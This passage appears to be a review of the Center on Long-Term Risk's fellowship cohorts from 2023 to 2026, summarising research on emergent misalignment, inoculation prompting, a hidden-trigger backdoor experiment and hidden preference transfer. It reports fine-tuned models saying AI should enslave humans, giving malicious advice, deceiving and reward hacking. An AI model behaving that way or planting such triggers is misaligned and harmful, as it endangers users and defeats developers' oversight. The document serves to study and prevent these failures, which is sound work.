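CLR also lost the staff who ran its work with the wider community, and it could not replace them immediately because its funding was uncertain. It hired a new community manager, Winston Oswald-Drummond, late in the year. The staffing gap may explain why so little is known about the 2023 fellows. Clifton's review of the year gives their number but no names, projects, survey scores or later jobs, and the trustees' report adds only that each had an experienced mentor for two months.

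*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), by Mukobi, Erlebach, Lauffer, Hammond, Chan and Clifton, is a CLR paper but not a fellowship project. Clifton described it as work with external collaborators, and CLR does not list it among projects that began in the fellowship. Two of its authors were former fellows, Lewis Hammond from 2021 and Chan from 2022, so it is better evidence that former fellows stayed in touch with CLR than of what the 2023 cohort did.

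The paper introduces a new version of Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances as they fight over Europe. Normally each supply centre that a player controls supports one army or fleet, and the aim is to conquer the most centres. In the new version, each centre that isn't supporting a unit earns its owner a point every year, and players try to maximise their points. For example, a player with five centres and two armies earns three points a year but is easier to invade than a player with five centres and five armies, who earns nothing.

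Everyone can therefore do well if all the players disarm, but each has to trust the others. Agents based on GPT-4 and other leading models of the time achieved high total welfare when they played with copies of themselves, and welfare was higher when they communicated more. However, a player that set out to exploit their restraint could succeed. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues had found a similar weakness in agents that adapt to their partner's idea of fairness.

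### Former fellows as mentors in 2024

For 2024, the programme's fifth year, CLR advertised six to twelve places on a two-month fellowship and again took ten fellows. Four of the eight mentors named in CLR's call had been fellows themselves: Julian Stastny, Macé, Cook and Taylor. None of the six mentors listed for 2023 is known to have been a fellow.

The mentors' projects also shifted towards language models. In 2023 most mentors offered projects on bargaining, game theory or decision theory, and only Clifton mentioned tests of language models. In 2024 four of the eight mentors proposed work with language models. Taylor, for instance, wanted to find out which training methods make a model more or less prone to conflict.

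CLR's trustees did not name the 2024 fellows or give any survey results, although they wrote that CLR collects feedback through surveys and interviews. They reported a grant to a former fellow, probably Kollin, for a master's degree at a top university. Towards the end of the year, CLR cut back its community work again because its leadership and strategy had changed and some temporary contracts had ended.

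### Neil Crawford and Niels Warncke

Only two of the twenty fellows in the 2023 and 2024 cohorts can be identified with any confidence. Neil Crawford was most likely a fellow in 2024. CLR lists Crawford's paper among projects that began in the fellowship, and the paper is dated 13 September 2024, about five weeks after that year's programme was due to end. The trustees included it among examples of CLR's research for 2024 but did not say that a fellow had written it.

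*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) criticises an argument for optimism that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made in 2013. Whether we should expect a good future affects what people who care about the long term should prioritise. If the future will be worth 100 units on average provided humanity survives, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth one unit. If the average is zero, the same reduction is worth nothing, and preventing the worst futures looks more important. Refuting Christiano's argument would remove one reason for optimism, but it would not show that the future will be bad. CLR has not reported what Crawford did next.

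Niels Warncke was probably a fellow in 2023 or 2024. CLR's programme page says that he took a full-time research job there after his fellowship but gives no date. He is not among the named fellows of 2021, 2022 or 2025, and CLR did not list him among its 2020 hires. It is unclear what he worked on as a fellow. He went on to be a lead author of the first paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more generally. After Taylor left, he took over CLR's experimental research, according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

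Warncke's testimonial is the only published reflection that appears to come from either of these two cohorts. He wrote that the fellowship was the first time he had "seriously engaged with s-risks", and that he learned a lot about doing good empirical research. CLR chose the quotation, and he was working there by then. There is no public evidence of whether the other eighteen or so fellows were as pleased.

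## The 2025 and 2026 cohorts

CLR's new aim for 2025, set out in its *2025 Plans*, was to become known by the end of the year as a leader in one area of research relevant to s-risks. It reasoned that many promising technical measures would have to go through AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community, so it needed expertise and contacts there. Most of its research would therefore be language-model experiments whose value outsiders could easily see.

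CLR considered three subjects and settled on personas, the consistent characters or sets of traits that models display. Spiteful or sadistic personas are especially worrying to a charity concerned with s-risks, because they would give a model a motive to cause suffering.

In 2025 CLR began asking mainly for experimental projects, encouraged people who knew little about its work to apply, and shortened the first application form. It also tied the fellowship more closely to recruitment for permanent research jobs. In 2025 it told people who wanted such a job to apply for the fellowship and mention their interest, and in 2026 it used the same application link for both.

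Beginners may have found it harder to get in by 2026. In its 2025 call for applications, CLR looked mainly for programming experience and told applicants that many past fellows had done little or no research. In 2026, it left out that statement and wanted research experience for the experimental projects, preferably with language models. University projects and work from other fellowships counted as experience.

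### Four places and one job in 2025

Four fellows started at the end of June 2025. Daniel Tan, Anders Cairns Woodruff and Arun Jose worked on personas. Matthew Hampton studied when and how to intervene against s-risks without making things worse.

In its review of the year, CLR wrote that it "hired 4 fellows", meaning that four people had places on the summer programme. Only Tan then got a staff job. CLR had hoped to hire three researchers in 2025, and he is the only one it named in the review. CLR called the 2025 fellowship its fifth, but it was the sixth, as CLR has run one every year since 2020.

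CLR reported a record number of applications in 2025 but did not give the figure. In 2024 it had received 219 applications and made ten offers, or 4.6 per cent. If the 2025 total was higher than in any earlier year, fewer than one applicant in fifty got a place. Some of the increase may be due to the shorter application form. CLR wrote that it had kept the cohort small to maintain the quality of the mentoring and the standard of the fellows.

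### How narrow training can spoil a model

The three fellows working on personas built on a discovery from earlier that year. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

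*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that experts who answered a survey failed to predict this effect. Its experiments suggest that models can learn to misbehave only in the narrow task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. Evans (2025) reported in an April talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, the main model the fellows went on to use.

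### Out-of-tune recorder solos

Woodruff, mentored by Mia Taylor, noticed that models misaligned in this way also tend to prefer music, art and atmospheres that most people dislike, whether they had been trained on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The project tested whether such tastes can also lead to misalignment.

For *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff picked some unpopular preferences and had Claude Sonnet 4 suggest more and write short conversations around them. In one, a user asks what kind of music the assistant likes, and it says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. The examples contain nothing harmful, and the answers don't go against the user's wishes. After training on them, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the questions from the original study 15.9 per cent of the time. Woodruff also found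 the effect in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

To check whether unpopularity was the cause, Woodruff trained models on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force. These models gave notably fewer misaligned answers. Woodruff also varied the length of the answers and the strength of the preferences. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the assistant stated them mildly and explained them at length.

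Several readers accepted the result but questioned what it meant. One asked whether there was anything that did not cause emergent misalignment. Another proposed training a model on deliberately worthless material, and someone replied with a link to a follow-up experiment in which this also caused emergent misalignment. Unpopular taste may therefore be one example of something broader, such as saying things that a normal assistant would not say. Woodruff's comparison with popular tastes is consistent with both the narrower and the broader explanation.

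Another reader asked how to tell a model that has become evil from one that has learned to say unpopular things, since the flat-Earth theory is also unpopular. The reader suggested asking the model about views that are unpopular but reasonable, such as the view that "follow your passion" is bad career advice. A commenter replied that the standard tests also count dangerous advice as misaligned, and described a model that gave unsafe instructions for clearing a jammed pistol. That model came from the commenter's own research, so it doesn't show what Woodruff's models had learned.

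A third suggestion concerned tone. Someone who names a terrible band with a smirk is trying to provoke, but an embarrassed answer is probably just honest. If models trained on embarrassed answers stayed well behaved, that would suggest they react to apparent provocation rather than to the taste itself. Woodruff varied how strongly the assistant expressed its preferences but did not test embarrassment.

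### Asking for the bad trait

Tan wanted to prevent such side effects. He says that his work in the fellowship became inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows it less afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Tan led the project and ran most of the experiments, Woodruff contributed the data on tastes and some of the tests, and Jose offered early ideas and feedback. The other four authors were Niels Warncke, Maxime Riché and Taylor of CLR, and David Demitri Africa of the UK AI Security Institute.

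A developer might want a model to answer in capital letters but have only training examples that are both in Spanish and in capitals.

1. The developer takes the examples as they are. In one, the user asks how many clips Natalia sold, and the correct answer begins "NATALIA VENDIÓ".
2. At the start of each example, the developer adds a system prompt, which is a general instruction to the model. This one asks for the unwanted trait: "You always speak in Spanish."
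3. The developer fine-tunes the model in the usual way.
4. The developer removes the instruction before using the model.

When Tan and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1, the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When they asked for capitals during training instead, it answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalization. The training data contained no examples of either combination. The table gives results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under two system prompts not used in this training.

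| Trait requested in training | Answers counted | "You are a helpful assistant." | The same, plus "Be concise." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | English in capitals | 35% | 75% |
| Capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters | 100% | 96% |
| Neither | Either of the above | 4% | 2% |

The method separated the traits in both directions, but adding two words to the test prompt more than doubled the success rate in the first row.

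Tan and colleagues think the method works because training changes a model less when the model already gives the example a high probability. An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish likely, so training does little to change the model's default behavior. Capital letters are still unlikely, so the model learns to use them.

They tested this idea with invented characters. They first taught a model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers. When those answers came with an ordinary prompt, the model started speaking German as Bob too, but when they came with "You are Alice", it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt had no such effect on a model that had skipped the first stage and so had not learned that Alice speaks German. In a similar experiment in which Alice used capitals, the Alice prompt worked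 less well.

The most important tests concerned emergent misalignment. The researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training examples that cause it: insecure code, reward hacking and Woodruff's unpopular tastes. They asked each trained model eight open questions, 100 times per question, and another model judged the answers. The instruction almost eliminated misaligned answers in all three cases, though the models still wrote insecure code or expressed unpopular tastes, as they had been trained to.

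They also tried two less obvious ways in which training can go wrong:

- **A hidden trigger.** They mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special marker in the user's message, with 6,000 examples of secure code. The resulting model was misaligned only when it saw the marker. An instruction to be evil only when the message contained "an unusual token" largely prevented this, even though it didn't identify the marker.
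- **A hidden preference.** They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers. A second copy trained on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from about 10 per cent. Instructions that mentioned owls prevented the change, even "You hate owls", but an instruction to love birds did not.

The owl result is hard to explain if the instruction works through its meaning, and Tan and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the word "owl" itself. Small changes in wording also mattered with insecure code, where instructions containing "malicious" brought misaligned answers close to zero, while "You are evil" had much less effect.

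The unwanted trait also remains in the model to some extent. Models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction became misaligned again when told they were evil, and to some degree even when told "You write secure code". The researchers studied only training on example answers, not reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

### What later researchers found

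Another team, which included researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, had the same idea. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reduced cheating on programming tests by adding instructions such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" during training. The two teams announced their papers together on 8 October 2025. According to CLR, Anthropic's concurrent and later work showed that the method prevents reward hacking and the resulting misalignment. The method would therefore probably have become known without CLR's fellowship, although Tan and colleagues tested it on different problems.

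CLR itself published some of the most serious criticism. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), by CLR researchers, repeats or adapts seven experiments from the two papers. The researchers suspected that a model might learn to show a trait only when it sees the training prompt, whatever that prompt says. If so, any fixed instruction used in training would look effective when the model was tested without it.

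They found some support for this. In the insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced misalignment, while an instruction describing general misalignment did not. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts did not suppress the traits, but the inoculation prompt weakened the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one. Training with thousands of rewordings of the instruction often restored the wanted trait but usually brought back some of the unwanted one. The researchers used weaker models than GPT-4.1 and ran each test only once, so they could not tell how much of the original effect was genuine.

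Research on the return of suppressed traits has also continued. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring back the bad behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one the training instruction produced. Similar wording predicts this less fully, so a developer can't rule out the behaviour's return just by avoiding certain phrases.

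Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the instruction with a small, removable set of extra model weights. They train this add-on to produce the unwanted trait, keep it fixed while they train a second one on the task, then remove the first. They report that this suppresses unwanted traits more strongly than the instruction does and also works for traits that are hard to bring out with a prompt.

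### How much did the summer change for Tan?

Tan had already co-written the original paper on emergent misalignment. He, Jan Betley and Warncke, who already worked at CLR, were its three equal first authors. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the paper on 25 February, seven weeks before fellowship applications closed. On 1 March, Tan published a list of open problems in the field.

Tan was also a doctoral student at University College London and had been a fellow at MATS, the AI safety training programme, under Owain Evans, another author of the paper. ML Anthology's *Tan, Daniel* page lists a 2024 conference paper on steering language models, which he wrote with co-authors including Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a 2021 CLR fellow.

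CLR therefore did not introduce Tan to research, emergent misalignment or its own staff. He would probably have continued in the field anyway. The fellowship may still have made a difference to this project, since in his testimonial on CLR's website he credits it with the development of inoculation prompting and "a long-term collaboration with the UK AISI".

In August 2026 Tan published a longer account, *How I made my career choices*. He wrote that two fellowships, one under Evans and one under Neel Nanda, had taught him that he burns out easily. He listed his job at CLR but not the CLR fellowship. He also wrote that he values freedom in his research and prefers a senior role at a less prestigious organisation to a junior role at an established one, which may explain why CLR appealed to him.

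In May 2026 he began a sabbatical with the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, and CLR said the move might become permanent. CLR no longer lists him among its staff.

### Eight fellows in 2026

The 2026 cohort was twice as large. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), six fellows worked on personas: Fadi Benzaima, Maxime Cugnon de Sévricourt, June Hunter, Jord Nguyen, Benjamin Sturgeon and Alejandro Wainstock. Ching Lam Choi studied safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that make conflict less damaging, with the 2022 fellow Nathaniel Sauerberg as an outside mentor. Cadence James worked on broad strategy for reducing s-risks, an area where CLR had expected to take at most one person.

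It is too early to judge how this cohort has done. CLR has not published application numbers, survey results or reflections by any of the eight fellows, and none of them appears among its current staff. CLR's *Transparency* (2026) page, updated in October, lists annual activities only up to 2025. The previous review came out in early December 2025, so the next one may follow soon.

### Were most new researchers former fellows?

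CLR's *Team* page lists the fellows of every year, so readers can check CLR's claim that most researchers it hired over the last four years had been fellows first. The page also fills gaps in CLR's annual reviews. For example, it confirms that Warncke was a fellow in 2024 and shows that Hannah Erlebach, a co-author of *Welfare Diplomacy*, was one in 2023.

The table includes the researchers who are known to have joined since mid-2022, and two who may have.

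| Researcher | Joined CLR | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Mia Taylor | 2022 | 2022 |
| Niels Warncke | By February 2025 | 2024 |
| Daniel Tan | 2025 | 2025 |
| Vili Kohonen | June 2026 | None |
| Anton Gonzalvez-Hawthorne | Probably after mid-2026 | None |
| Anthony DiGiovanni | Date unknown | 2020 |
| Paul Knott | Date unknown | None |

Four of these seven had been fellows, or three of five without the two whose starting dates are unknown. The claim is plausible but not certain, because CLR may also have hired researchers who have since left and aren't on the current page. It fits the years up to 2025 better than 2026, when neither of the apparent new hires had been a fellow.

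Only two of CLR's six current researchers, DiGiovanni and Warncke, are former fellows. In June 2026 CLR started a scheme for affiliates, who choose their own research topics. Two of its four members are former fellows: Hampton, who is studying for a master's degree at the University of Chicago, and James Faville from the 2022 cohort.
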